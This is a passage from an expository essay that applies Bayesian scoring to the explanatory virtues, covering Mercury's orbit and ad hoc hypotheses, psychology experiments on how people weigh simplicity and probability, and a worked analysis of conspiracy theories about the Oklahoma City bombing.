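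Jefferys and Berger compare general relativity with the adjusted Newtonian theory using figures that Charles Lane Poor, an opponent of relativity, published in 1921. Poor gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 arcseconds per century, with an uncertainty that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. General relativity predicted 42.9. For the adjusted Newtonian theory, Jefferys and Berger assume that small corrections were more probable than large ones and that either direction was equally likely. They represent this with a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50, since much larger corrections would have visibly disturbed the orbits of Venus, the earth and Mars.

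| In arcseconds per century | General relativity | Adjusted Newtonian theory |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the prediction | 42.9 | 0 |
| Standard deviation, including measurement error | 2.0 | 50.04 |
| Probability density at 41.6 | 0.16 | 0.0056 |

The density is the probability per arcsecond near the observed value. Poor's data favour general relativity, which Poor rejected, by a factor of 28.6, or 4.8 bits, when calculated from unrounded densities.

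General relativity doesn't win by fitting better. A Newtonian correction of exactly 41.6 would give the observation a density of 0.20, slightly higher than general relativity's 0.16. But nobody had a reason to choose 41.6 before measuring Mercury's orbit, and spreading the probability over all the corrections that astronomers might have needed reduces the density by a factor of 35. (This is the penalty that the marginal likelihood imposes on a coin of unknown bias.)

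The standard deviation of 50 is a guess, but Jefferys and Berger show that no other choice brings the factor below 27.76. Even if the distribution isn't normal, the factor is at least 15 as long as the distribution is symmetric and decreases away from zero. The assumption of symmetry matters more, because a patch that could only make the orbit advance would have all its probability on that side, which would double its density at 41.6 and halve the factor from 28.6 to about 14.

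None of these factors is a posterior probability. An astronomer who initially considered an adjusted Newtonian theory 100 times as probable as general relativity would still consider it 3.5 times as probable after this one observation. The individual patches also had problems. For example, Harold Jeffreys argued in 1921 that there was too little matter near the sun to form the required ring.

### Popper, Lakatos and Deutsch on bad patches

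Popper, who held that scientific theories must be falsifiable, objected to revisions that only remove a conflict with the evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, but Michelson and Morley's experiments seemed to contradict this. FitzGerald and Lorentz responded by proposing electrical effects of the ether that were exactly large enough to produce the results. Popper complained that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment".

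Le Verrier also proposed Neptune to restore agreement between Newton's theory and observation, so if that purpose made a patch bad, astronomers should have rejected Neptune before anyone looked for it. It makes more sense to ask whether the patch has consequences that someone can check separately. Worrall calls Duhem's problem the most direct objection to Popper's claim that scientific theories are falsifiable. If Newton's theory predicts planetary positions only when combined with auxiliary hypotheses, a wrong prediction can refute the combination but not the theory alone.

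Gershman goes further and treats "ad hoc" as only a label for hypotheses with low priors that make the evidence very probable. On this view, good and bad ad hoc hypotheses differ only in their priors and likelihoods. This is mathematically correct, but people find it hard to say how probable they would have considered a hypothesis before they needed it, so Popper's suspicion of ad hoc hypotheses is still useful in practice.

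Lakatos described a research programme as a "hard core" of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists may change to protect the core when predictions fail. He judged such changes by whether they led to new predictions and whether observations confirmed some of them. The Neptune hypothesis easily meets this standard, while the Vulcan hypothesis led to a new prediction that observations never confirmed.

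Lakatos's standard works best in hindsight. During the early searches for Vulcan, an astronomer could not have known whether the next search would succeed, and the standard sets no deadline. It is also too strict about patches that are true but yield no striking new prediction. Astronomers who blamed tidal friction and similar effects for the moon's motion had no precise theory of those effects, so they could not make such a prediction, yet on Dorling's figures they were right to keep Newton's theory. A Bayesian can accept both this patch and the one that posited Neptune, while recognizing that finding Neptune raised the probability of Newton's theory and blaming tidal friction only prevented a large fall.

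The physicist David Deutsch proposed that good explanations should be both falsifiable and hard to vary, meaning that people can't easily change them to fit contradictory evidence. An exponent slightly different from 2 in Newton's law of gravity is easy to vary, because an astronomer could have chosen another value if the unexplained advance of Mercury's orbit had been 20 or 60 arcseconds per century. General relativity is harder to vary because changing its prediction would have meant changing the theory itself.

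Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into a formula. A hypothesis is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

log(probability of the data) − complexity

If complexity is the description length in bits, this is the Bayesian score again, with that length setting the prior. The formula therefore compares a hypothesis with its close neighbours, using virtues the score already includes. A hypothesis can pass even if a very different one would score much higher. Whether it passes also depends on how people measure complexity and what they count as a small change.

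A more serious problem is that the formula can count an adjusted law as hard to vary, although such laws are just what Deutsch wanted to exclude. Once an astronomer has chosen the exponent that best fits Mercury's orbit, any small change to it worsens the fit without necessarily making the law simpler. The formula keeps the data fixed, but Deutsch's idea concerns what would have happened if the data had been different. Averaging over all possible corrections, as Jefferys and Berger do, captures that idea better.

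### How people revise conflicting beliefs

A long tradition, which psychologists trace to William James, holds that someone who finds a contradiction among their beliefs should change as little as possible. *Changing your mind* (Walsh and Johnson-Laird, 2009) compared this view, called minimalism, with the hypothesis that people try to explain how the contradiction arose. Suppose someone believes that pressing a switch lights a lamp, hears that Ana pressed the switch, and sees that the lamp is dark. They could remove the contradiction by giving up either of the first two beliefs. They could also remove it by deciding that the bulb has burnt out, but that adds a new belief and weakens the general rule about the switch.

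All four of Walsh and Johnson-Laird's experiments supported the explanatory hypothesis. *Explanatory reasoning*, an overview of this research, reports that people spontaneously explain inconsistencies they notice and use those explanations to reject or weaken general claims. *Cognitive changes from explanations* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2013) reports two further experiments in which people revised their beliefs faster if they already had an explanation in mind.

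*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) describes three studies in which people consistently preferred revisions guided by explanations, whether they received the explanations or had to think of them. Their revisions often seemed larger than necessary, which counts against the usual versions of minimalism, the view that people change their beliefs as little as possible. But formal theories of belief revision rank possible changes in different ways, so "minimal" has no single meaning, and someone could devise a ranking that fits people's choices better.

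Explanatory revision is often sensible. Suppose the bulb has a 1 in 20 chance of having burnt out, and the report that Ana pressed the switch has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. If the lamp then stays dark, there is an 84% chance that the bulb has burnt out and a 17% chance that Ana never pressed the switch (both could be true). The general rule is therefore the better belief to weaken here, and counting changed beliefs would not have shown that.

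People also judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts, which is a mistake whatever their priors. In *The evaluation of diagnostic explanations for inconsistencies* (2005), participants rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone. For the lamp, the equivalent would be rating "a power surge burnt out the bulb" as more probable than "there was a power surge". The physicians who overrated a two-step sequence made the same mistake. The extra step makes the lamp story more satisfying because it connects the surge to the dark lamp, but it can't make the story more probable.

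*Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* examined rescues more directly. Participants received conflicting information from two sources. They invented an auxiliary hypothesis in 27% of cases even when cues would have let them dismiss either source as unreliable. This shows that people readily think of rescues, but we would need to know their priors to tell whether they believe them too strongly.

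Gershman describes an experiment in which the researchers controlled the auxiliary hypothesis. Participants chose between two mines that yielded gold or rocks, and each participant played two versions. In one, they knew that a tycoon would sometimes replace a mine's contents with gold, and in the other that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks, but they never knew when. Rocks were better evidence about a mine than gold in the tycoon's version, because the tycoon might have put the gold there, and the reverse was true in the bandit's. Participants learned more from bad outcomes in the tycoon's version than in the bandit's, as the Bayesian account predicts, though they also showed an overall bias towards optimism.

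Teachers meet the same problem when they use surprising results to correct misconceptions. Gershman cites a study in which middle-school students saw two blocks of different weights hit the ground at the same time. Some decided the heavier block had landed first, but by too little to see, and others decided the blocks actually weighed the same. The educational psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer recommend presenting such results with a plausible alternative theory. Dorling's calculations suggest that this should help because a failed prediction weakens a theory only slightly when no rival explains the result better.

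*Latest results* (2012) summarises five studies in which Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found that people had more trouble detecting an inconsistency once they had explained it. If this also happens outside the laboratory, someone who has rescued a hypothesis from five failures may not remember them all, and so may still be as confident in it as was reasonable after the first.

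## How people weigh the virtues in experiments

Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that people give the explanatory virtues the wrong weights. Studies of overgeneralisation and of how people revise contradictory beliefs are consistent with this idea, but they don't measure the weights. Most experiments that come closer to measuring them set simplicity against probability, and one sets descriptiveness against co-explanation.

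### Simplicity against probability

In the experiment about Cheryl's symptoms, probability alone could explain why people preferred pregnancy to three separate causes. Lombrozo (2007) points out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that participants had also estimated the probability of each cause, and that the product of their estimates for the three separate causes was lower than their estimate for pregnancy.

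In an experiment with 48 students, Lombrozo asked them to explain the symptoms of an alien called Treda, who has sore minttels and purple spots. The possible causes were three invented diseases. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes the first, and a Humel infection always causes the second. Among the students who were told nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's alone as the most satisfying explanation. That is a sensible answer if all three diseases are equally rare.

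In a second experiment, 144 students were told how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's always affected 50, but the numbers for the other two varied between students. In a third experiment, 108 students learned the frequencies by watching slides of healthy and sick aliens. The table shows four conditions used in both experiments, with calculations that assume the diseases are independent.

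| Probability of having both other diseases, compared with Tritchet's | Chose Tritchet's (written figures) | Chose Tritchet's (slides) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/15 as probable | 94% | 96% |
| 1.1 times as probable | 89% | 59% |
| 2 times as probable | 67% | 56% |
| 10 times as probable | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo fitted a curve to the choices in the second experiment. The curve's constant measures the initial advantage people give the simple explanation, like a prior, and its slope measures how strongly they respond to differences in probability, like a weight. The initial advantage was a factor of about 4 (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6), or two bits, so the complex explanation had to be about four times as probable as the simple one to compete equally. The slope was 0.8, not reliably different from the ideal value of 1. With slides, the initial advantage fell to a factor of about 2 and the slope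 to 0.62, so those students did underweight probability somewhat.

Each student made only one choice, so these numbers describe groups. The analysis treats the share of students who chose an explanation as the probability students assigned to it. But if everyone chose the more probable explanation, they would all switch to the complex one as soon as it became slightly more probable. A mixture of students who ignored the figures and students who followed them could also produce intermediate percentages.

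Much of the bias seems to come from having to work out a joint probability. In a fourth experiment, with 48 students, having both other diseases was 1.5 times as probable as having Tritchet's. When Lombrozo told students that about 73 aliens had both, only 17% chose Tritchet's, compared with 61% in the second experiment. Without that figure, 46% still chose Tritchet's when asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. Yet 69% of the students in the second experiment could calculate a joint probability when given one as a maths problem. As in Enke and Zimmermann's study of overlapping estimates, many people could do the arithmetic but didn't use it.

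Choosing a simple explanation may also change what people remember. About 7% of the aliens on the slides had Tritchet's. When having both other diseases was twice as probable as having Tritchet's, students who still chose Tritchet's estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while the others estimated 8%. Lombrozo suspected that the choice had inflated the estimate. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo tested this by varying whether people explained or estimated first, and concluded that committing to a simple but less likely explanation distorts memory. Someone who later uses the remembered frequency as a prior will favour the simple explanation even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly.

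### Which causes people count

Pacer and Lombrozo mainly wanted to know which causes people count when they judge how simple an explanation is. Suppose insomnia and loss of appetite explain why Billy is tired and losing weight. A longer explanation adds that depression caused the insomnia and the loss of appetite. It names three causes instead of two, but only one of them, depression, is left unexplained.

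In four experiments, people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, rather than those with fewer causes in total. The first experiment recruited 68 people online to learn about invented diseases, but only 36 passed the reading checks. The preference for fewer unexplained causes weakened but did not disappear when frequencies favoured the more complex explanation, and it was stronger when the root cause was strongly linked to its effects.

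Counting this way often agrees with probability. Suppose depression has a prior of 1/16 and produces both insomnia and loss of appetite half the time. The three-cause explanation then has a log-prior of −4 − 1 = −5 bits. If insomnia and loss of appetite each have a 1/16 chance of arising separately, the two-cause explanation has a log-prior of −8 bits. The three-cause explanation is eight times as probable, because a cause lowers an explanation's probability only slightly when another cause explains it.

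People also have to decide whether an explanation that doesn't mention a cause leaves open whether that cause is present (the razor of silence) or implies that it is absent (the razor of denial). In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested whether people ignore absent causes even when an explanation explicitly rules them out.

In one example, an antique clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both faults, while worn gears would make it run slow and a winding malfunction would make it skip hours. The three causes are independent and equally common.

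| Explanation | Prior if each cause is in 20% of clocks | Prior if each is in 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Spring-plugs, whatever else is wrong | 20% | 80% |
| Gears and winding, whatever else is wrong | 4% | 64% |
| Spring-plugs, but not gears or winding | 12.8% | 3.2% |
| Gears and winding, but not spring-plugs | 3.2% | 12.8% |

When the causes are rare, the single cause is more probable whether or not one counts absent causes. When they are common, the single cause is still more probable if one ignores absent causes. But if one counts them, the pair is four times as probable as the single cause, because a clock with only one of the causes is unusual.

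In the first of three studies, 291 adults compared simple and complex explanations that stated which causes were absent. They answered on a scale from −5 (complex) to 5 (simple). Among those who judged which explanation was more probable given the faults, the average was 1.84 when causes were rare. When causes were common, correct reasoning would have reversed this preference, giving about −1.84, but the average was 1.13. Among people who judged both rare and common causes, 43% always favoured the simple explanation and 14% correctly switched to the complex one when causes were common.

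The second study, with 389 adults, tested scenarios in which the evidence depended on which causes were absent. Refilling machine A takes four ounces of oil, and refilling B or C takes two ounces each. If exactly four ounces are missing, either only A needed a refill or only B and C did. In the comparison scenarios, extra refills would not have changed the evidence. Making absent causes relevant raised the share of people with the correct pattern from 16% to 34%. When refills were common, it also reduced the average preference for the simple explanation by about one point, though people still slightly favoured it.

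The third study, with 302 adults, replaced absences with alternative causes. Each machine was in high-power or low-power mode, rather than on or off, and used electricity in both modes. The average rating was 2.19 when high power was rare and −1.89 when it was common, close to the reversal that probability requires. With machines that were on or off, the averages were 2.52 and −0.90. Even so, only 55% of participants showed the correct pattern with two modes, compared with 49% with on and off.

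Lombrozo's students may also have ignored absent causes. In the last row of the earlier table, 610 of the 750 aliens had one of the two diseases other than Tritchet's, and 620 had the other. Having both of these diseases is ten times as probable as having Tritchet's if each explanation leaves open whether the alien has the remaining diseases. But having both without Tritchet's is about 290 times as probable as having only Tritchet's. The wording allowed both interpretations, so the size of the students' mistake depends on which one they adopted.

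### Simplicity as a guide to priors and likelihoods

Simplicity might affect a hypothesis's prior, its likelihood or the final judgment directly. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, proposed that people use two opposing rules of thumb, taking simplicity as a sign of a high prior and complexity as a sign of a good fit.

In the first study, 71 people who passed the memory checks read about elves and other invented creatures with unfamiliar diseases. Some judged the prior, or whether a randomly chosen creature was more likely to have one disease or two. Others judged the likelihood, or whether a patient was more likely to develop both symptoms from a single disease that could cause both or from two diseases that could cause one symptom each. On a scale from −5 (one disease) to 5 (two diseases), the prior ratings averaged −2.19 and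 the likelihood ratings averaged 1.41.

The second study varied how reliably the diseases caused their symptoms but kept the likelihoods of the two explanations roughly equal. For example, two diseases that each cause their own symptom 90% of the time produce both symptoms about 80% of the time, so the study had the single disease cause both 80% of the time too. The 66 participants favoured the single disease by 3.81 points when the diseases always caused their symptoms, but by only 2.48 when the two diseases each did so 70% of the time. Johnson and colleagues take this to mean that people give complex explanations more credit for fit when causes are uncertain. Their other studies found a stronger preference for simplicity in physical systems than in social ones, so people also seem to adjust their priors to the context.

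People make a similar mistake when they fit curves to data. Johnson and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people chose curves that were too complex to predict well. Participants thought the more complex curves fit the data better even when simpler ones fit equally well. A person who favours too few causes in a diagnosis may therefore still choose a curve that is too complex.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked 233 adults for priors, likelihoods and an overall judgment of each explanation. Participants gave the simple explanation a higher average prior (33% against 23%) and a higher likelihood (81% against 66%). Johnson and colleagues had found the opposite for likelihood. In a further study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo obtained both likelihood results and traced the disagreement partly to what the wording implied about whether symptoms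 occur independently.

Hypotheses can differ in co-explanation. Suppose that one disease causes each of two symptoms half the time. Both symptoms appear in half of patients if the disease causes them together, but in only a quarter if it causes them independently. Two independent diseases that each cause one symptom half the time also produce both in a quarter of patients. A single disease that causes the symptoms together is therefore twice as likely to produce both as either alternative, a one-bit advantage in likelihood.

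The simple explanation still scored 27 points higher on a 100-point scale after adjusting for people's stated priors and likelihoods. In a second study, another 233 adults received the numbers the first group had supplied. Simplicity now added 13 points to judgments of probability, about half the earlier effect, and 24 points to judgments of satisfaction, where the effect hardly changed. Asking people only which explanation is most satisfying may therefore overstate how much simplicity distorts their beliefs.

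People who add these extra points count simplicity twice, much like someone who penalises a parameter in both the prior and the marginal likelihood.

### Ease, labels and efficiency

Some researchers doubt that the number of causes produces the bias towards simpler explanations. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, a preprint, reports that bias in judgments of posterior probability disappeared when the complex explanation came in a form that was easier to process, and also after people had seen several similar problems. The number of causes stayed the same in both cases. On this account, people favour explanations that take less effort to think about, and explanations with fewer causes often take less effort.

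The third study of absent causes fits this account too. Once each machine had two modes, both explanations had to specify the state of all three machines, so neither was obviously easier to think about. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo acknowledge that ease of processing may have contributed to the original bias. The change in wording may therefore have worked either by drawing attention to absent causes or by making the two explanations equally hard to process.

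The preprint also found that mathematical errors biased people's priors towards complexity. The average priors in the 2022 study are consistent with this. If each disease had a prior of 33% and the diseases were independent, the prior for having two would be about 11%, not the 23% that people gave. People can thus give the simple explanation a higher prior than the complex one and still overestimate the complex one's prior.

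Another preprint, *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes three experiments, with 1,312 participants in total, in which labelling an explanation "simplest" made people choose it more often than the base rates or the rules of probability justified. The labels "most complex" and "most unifying" had less consistent effects. The label "simplest" swayed people less when the explanations were more familiar and less mathematical, so studies about aliens with invented diseases may exaggerate its effect in ordinary life.

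Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison suggest that the preference for simplicity extends beyond explanations. According to Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, they ran seven experiments with 2,820 participants. People learned about simple and complex ways of producing an outcome, then judged either which better explained why it had happened or which was the more appealing way to bring it about. For both judgments, people preferred the simple option when they weren't given statistics on how common or reliable the causes were, but this preference often weakened or reversed when they were.

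This suggests that people may judge explanations partly as they judge plans. The parallel is an imperfect guide to truth. Someone who wants to light a room has a reason to use one switch instead of two, but that reason does not make it more likely that one switch turned on the light last night. Still, the reversal shows that people can give up the preference when they have relevant information.

Preferring efficient methods is also different from wanting to save mental effort. The preprint *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies in which 766 people judged explanations with either accuracy or efficiency as their goal. They relied on simplicity more when aiming for accuracy, usually combined it with probability, and made slower but more accurate judgments when they used it. This suggests that simplicity is not mainly a shortcut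 for saving time. But the studies relied on people's own reports of which information they had used, so they can't rule out that people were drawn to explanations that were easy to process without noticing it.

### When people prefer complex explanations

The preference can reverse with explanations from everyday life. Zemla, Sloman, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado collected answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for easy explanations. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, the topics included history, public health, law and social policy. Participants rated each explanation's overall quality and many separate features, including simplicity, coherence, apparent truth and how well the writer expressed it.

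Improbable Research's *People’s preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017) quotes researchers who found a positive correlation of 0.49 between the rated complexity of explanations and their rated quality. The researchers had expected complex explanations to receive lower ratings. If the relationship is linear, complexity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in quality. The correlation can't show that complexity itself made the explanations better, because a complex answer may also contain more detail, describe a mechanism or come from a writer who knows more.

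Rated complexity also differs from the number of causes, since an answer can describe one cause at length. Lim and Oppenheimer found that people want complicated events to have complicated explanations, but they may want this kind of detail. A later study by Zemla and colleagues, described in Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's review, compared explanations with different numbers of causes. Preferences varied, but telling people how the causes worked made them more favourable to complex explanations.

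Causes also play different roles in the two groups of studies. In the clearest alien cases, one disease guarantees both symptoms, so adding a second makes the explanation less probable without improving the fit. A historical event such as a war may have several contributing causes, none of which made it certain. If one cause would produce the event 10% of the time, and that cause together with a second would produce it 80% of the time, adding the second makes the event eight times as likely. That is a gain of three bits, so the second cause improves the explanation's score if its prior given the first is above 1/8. People can therefore prefer one cause in the alien cases and two in the historical ones while using the same set of weights.

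### Connections and unseen effects

Fewer experiments have studied fit and connection. Medin, Altom, Edelson and Freko (1982) taught people about an invented disease through descriptions of patients, who tended to have both or neither of certain paired symptoms. People then tended to judge new patients more likely to have the disease if their symptoms preserved this connection.

Descriptiveness alone can't produce this preference. Suppose that half of patients with a disease have both of two symptoms and half have neither. Each symptom then has a probability of one half, so a patient with both and a patient with only one have the same descriptiveness, −2 bits. But the probability of having both symptoms is one half, and the probability of having only one is zero. Choosing the first patient shows that people give co-explanation some weight, but it doesn't show whether that weight is too high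 or too low.

A hypothesis's latent scope is the range of effects it predicts that nobody has yet observed or ruled out. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2011) found that people also tend to prefer hypotheses with narrower latent scope, even when this makes no difference to the probabilities. This error is called latent-scope bias.

Suppose two illnesses each affect 5% of people, and nobody has both. Both always cause a rash, and the second also always causes low iron. Nothing else causes either effect. A patient has a rash, but nobody has measured her iron. She is equally likely to have either illness, because they are equally common and both always cause a rash. But someone with latent-scope bias will favour the first illness because it doesn't cause low iron, the effect nobody has checked.

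Johnson, Rajeev-Kumar and Keil (2016) traced the bias to how people fill in missing evidence. In this example, only 5% of the population has low iron, so someone might guess that the patient's iron is normal and conclude that she has the first illness. But half of the people with a rash have low iron, so the general rate is the wrong one to use. A person could therefore weight descriptiveness and co-explanation correctly and still make the mistake by treating a guess as evidence.

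### Descriptiveness against co-explanation

Hattersley and colleagues tested the two weights directly. They recruited 172 psychology students at a British university and analysed the answers of 109. Fifty-three of the other 63 had failed a question checking whether they understood the task.

The students played doctors who treat aliens. In each of ten trials, an alien had three symptoms and a virus that came in two variants. Students saw 19 earlier patients with each variant, each shown as a dot that indicated the patient's symptoms. No earlier patient had all three symptoms. Students then gave their diagnosis on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant no preference.

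Hattersley and colleagues calculated the virtues by adding the new alien to each group as a twentieth patient. The probability of all three symptoms was therefore 1/20 under both variants, which set the two virtues directly against each other. In one trial, the variants had these scores, converted here to bits:

| | Variant G-a | Variant G-b |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −2.51 | −3.00 |
| Co-explanation | −1.81 | −1.32 |
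| Log-likelihood | −4.32 | −4.32 |

Eight trials had a more descriptive variant, and students chose it 64% of the time on average. This was reliably above 50%, but students varied widely. Their scores on a questionnaire about belief in conspiracy theories were unrelated to this preference.

If students gave descriptiveness a fixed extra weight, their preference should have been stronger when the variants differed more. In the trial above, a student who doubled the weight on descriptiveness would favour G-a by 1.4 to 1, and a gap of two bits would raise this to 4 to 1. Hattersley and colleagues found no such increase. The preference tended to be stronger when the difference was small, but not significantly so. They measured the difference in probabilities, though, rather than in bits. A difference of 0.05 is half a bit between 0.175 and 0.125 but a full bit between 0.10 and 0.05, so their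 analysis doesn't quite test what a fixed weight would predict.

A larger problem is that the students most interested in connections between symptoms appeared to care most about descriptiveness. Forty-five students said they had looked for the variant in which symptoms occurred together more often, and they chose the more descriptive variant 80% of the time. Thirty said they had looked for the variant with more patients who had any symptoms, and they chose the more descriptive variant only 44% of the time. The other 34, who used another strategy or gave none, chose it 59% of the time.

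This happened because a patient with two symptoms counts towards the frequency of both. With the probability of all three symptoms fixed, more pairs of symptoms mean higher descriptiveness and lower co-explanation. The effect is easiest to see in an extreme, invented trial:

| | Variant P | Variant Q |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients with two symptoms (5 for each pair) | 15 | 0 |
| Earlier patients with one symptom (5 for each symptom) | 0 | 15 |
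| Earlier patients with no symptoms | 4 | 4 |
| Descriptiveness, with the new patient included | −2.59 | −5.21 |
| Co-explanation, with the new patient included | −1.73 | +0.89 |
| Log-likelihood | −4.32 | −4.32 |

Q has more co-explanation, even though no earlier patient with Q had two symptoms at once. Each of its symptoms is so rare on its own that even one patient with all three is more than chance would predict. A student who wants a diagnosis that connects symptoms would naturally choose P, and that choice would count in the experiment as a preference for descriptiveness.

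Students may also have had a good reason to think P more likely to produce all three symptoms. Nineteen patients are too few to show that a combination never occurs, so a sensible doctor would estimate its probability from the rest of the records. If the doctor assumed that the symptoms were independent, the estimate based on the earlier patients would be eight times as high under P as under Q. Choosing P would then mean choosing the higher likelihood, with no special preference for either of its parts. Hattersley and colleagues made the probability of the new combination look unknown because they worried that students who saw equal frequencies would answer 5.

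They suggest a better design, in which one hypothesis always has the same advantage in likelihood, but the advantage comes entirely from descriptiveness in some trials and entirely from co-explanation in others. For example, disease Z from the earlier examples matches disease X on descriptiveness and leads it by two bits on co-explanation. A new disease W, in which 40% of patients have both symptoms and the rest have neither, matches disease Y on co-explanation and leads it by two bits on descriptiveness.

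| | Probability of each symptom | Probability of both | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.00 | −1.32 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.4 | −2.00 | +0.68 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.1 | −4.64 | +1.32 |
| W | 0.4 | 0.4 | −2.64 | +1.32 |

If the priors are equal and a patient has both symptoms, Z is four times as probable as X, and W is four times as probable as Y. Someone who weighs co-explanation and descriptiveness equally should therefore be as confident in choosing Z over X as in choosing W over Y. Greater confidence in Z would suggest extra weight on co-explanation, while greater confidence in W would suggest extra weight on descriptiveness. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

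To measure a weight, researchers would also have to vary the size of the lead and test the same people repeatedly. Otherwise they could not tell whether a virtue's influence grows with the lead or is a fixed bonus, or whether the results reflect a general tendency or a mixture of strategies. The measured weights also depend on the choice of variables. If a student treats each pair of symptoms as one fact but the researcher counts the symptoms separately, the student may weight the two virtues equally and still appear to favour one.

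## Conspiracy theories as a test of the imbalance account

If people reason badly when they misweight the explanatory virtues, belief in conspiracy theories should be one of the clearest cases. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that believers give too much weight to descriptiveness and co-explanation, and too little to simplicity and to contextual priors such as reasonable trust in institutions. A theory that makes odd facts likely and ties them together will then seem to believers more probable than it is, even after it has grown complicated and requires many people to have lied.

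Wojtowicz and DeDeo suspect, for two reasons, that conspiracy theorists give too much weight to some explanatory virtues and too little to others. People who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others, as they would if they judged every explanation by the same unbalanced standard. And in an experiment, leading people to see illusory correlations in neutral material, such as stock returns, strengthened their belief in conspiracy theories. Kish (2021), in *Making Sense of Explanations*, quotes Wojtowicz comparing these theories to unhealthy snacks, which satisfy a taste for salt, fat and sugar at the expense of other nutrients.

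### The Oklahoma City bombing

In April 1995, a truck bomb at a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. Just over an hour later, a police officer stopped Timothy McVeigh for driving without number plates and found a loaded pistol. A jury later convicted McVeigh of murder. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) defines a conspiracy theory as one that explains an event by the secret actions of a fairly small group. The official account is also a conspiracy theory by that definition, because McVeigh had accomplices.

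Keeley examines a rival theory that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms was watching the plotters, meant to arrest them at the last moment and lost track of them. According to the theory, the bureau then hid its failure by framing McVeigh, who had helped build the bomb without knowing how the others would use it.

Conspiracy theories start from what Keeley calls errant data. The official account leaves some of these data unexplained, such as early news reports that the bureau had received a warning and the claim that none of its staff were in the building. Other data seem to contradict it, such as the ringleader's flight in a car without plates, which a capable ringleader would be unlikely to attempt.

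Suppose the official account treats these three facts as independent and gives each a probability of 1/8. The bureau theory gives each a probability of 1/2, but the three occur together or not at all because they all depend on one hidden cause, the bureau's secret knowledge of the plot. The priors in the table are relative to the official account, and all the numbers are invented.

| In bits | Official account | Bureau theory |
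|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −9 | −3 |
| Co-explanation | 0 | +2 |
| Simplicity | 0 | −4 |
| Contextual prior | 0 | −6 |
| Total | −9 | −11 |

The official account is only four times as probable as the conspiracy theory. Keeley also finds the theory somewhat plausible at this stage. The bureau wanted to repair its image after a disastrous raid at Waco, undercover agents have incited crimes before, and other agencies have covered up their mistakes.

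The FBI and other agencies later investigated the bombing and reported no such plot, and the press didn't report one either, so a believer has to add them all to the cover-up. If the FBI, the other agencies and the press each had a one in eight chance of keeping quiet, the theory loses another nine bits and falls to −20. The official account is now 2,048 times as probable.

Someone who doubles the weight on descriptiveness and co-explanation, and halves the weight on everything else, will still prefer the enlarged theory. They score it at −11.5 and the official account at −18, so it seems to them about 90 times as probable. Neither change is enough alone, so with these numbers a believer must both overvalue descriptiveness and co-explanation and undervalue the penalty for the cover-up.

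A conspiracy theory can quickly become less probable as the number of people who must keep the secret grows. Keeley thinks it implausible that nobody in a large agency would reveal such a secret out of guilt or self-interest, if only to a lover or relative. If each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of revealing a secret in a given year, the secret has a 37% chance of lasting the year. With 1,000 people, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

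The three errant facts also make the theory look stronger than it is, because believers went looking for them. Keeley points out that even the best possible theory would not fit all the available data, since some of the data are false. If an investigation produces 100 details and each has a 1 in 8 chance of looking odd, 12 or 13 will probably look odd even if the official account is true. Suppose the bureau theory gives each further detail an even chance of looking odd. Each detail that looks ordinary then favours the official account by 0.8 bits, and ten of them cancel the theory's eight-bit lead in likelihood. A person who sees only the odd details could weigh all four terms correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

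Keeley does not reject conspiracy theories for being unfalsifiable. Scientists can assume that nature isn't hiding evidence from them, but people investigating a conspiracy cannot assume this of their suspects. Keeley even allows that, if someone is hiding the truth, missing or contrary evidence ought to count in the theory's favour. This goes too far. If an innocent agency would certainly deny involvement, a guilty one cannot be more likely to deny it, so a denial can only lower the probability of guilt or leave it unchanged.

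### What people see in conspiracy theories

In *The Compelling Complexity of Conspiracy Theories*, Marsh, Coachys and Kleinberg tested whether ordinary people find conspiracy theories complex. In the first experiment, 192 people read explanations of ten subjects, including the death of Princess Diana and the moon landing, with conspiracy theories for half of the subjects and factual explanations for the rest. In the second, 200 people read invented theories that matched the factual versions in causal structure and number of elements. One pair explained the cartoon *The Jetsons* either as propaganda funded by the Soviet government or as a show the American government funded to raise morale. All ratings were on a scale from 0 to 100.

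| | Real conspiracy theories | Invented conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, conspiracy against factual | 45.7 against 41.1 | 40.5 against 33.3 |
| Believability, conspiracy against factual | 36.0 against 70.3 | 14.7 against 77.9 |
| Correlation of complexity with believability, conspiracy | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Correlation of complexity with believability, factual | −0.13 | −0.13 |

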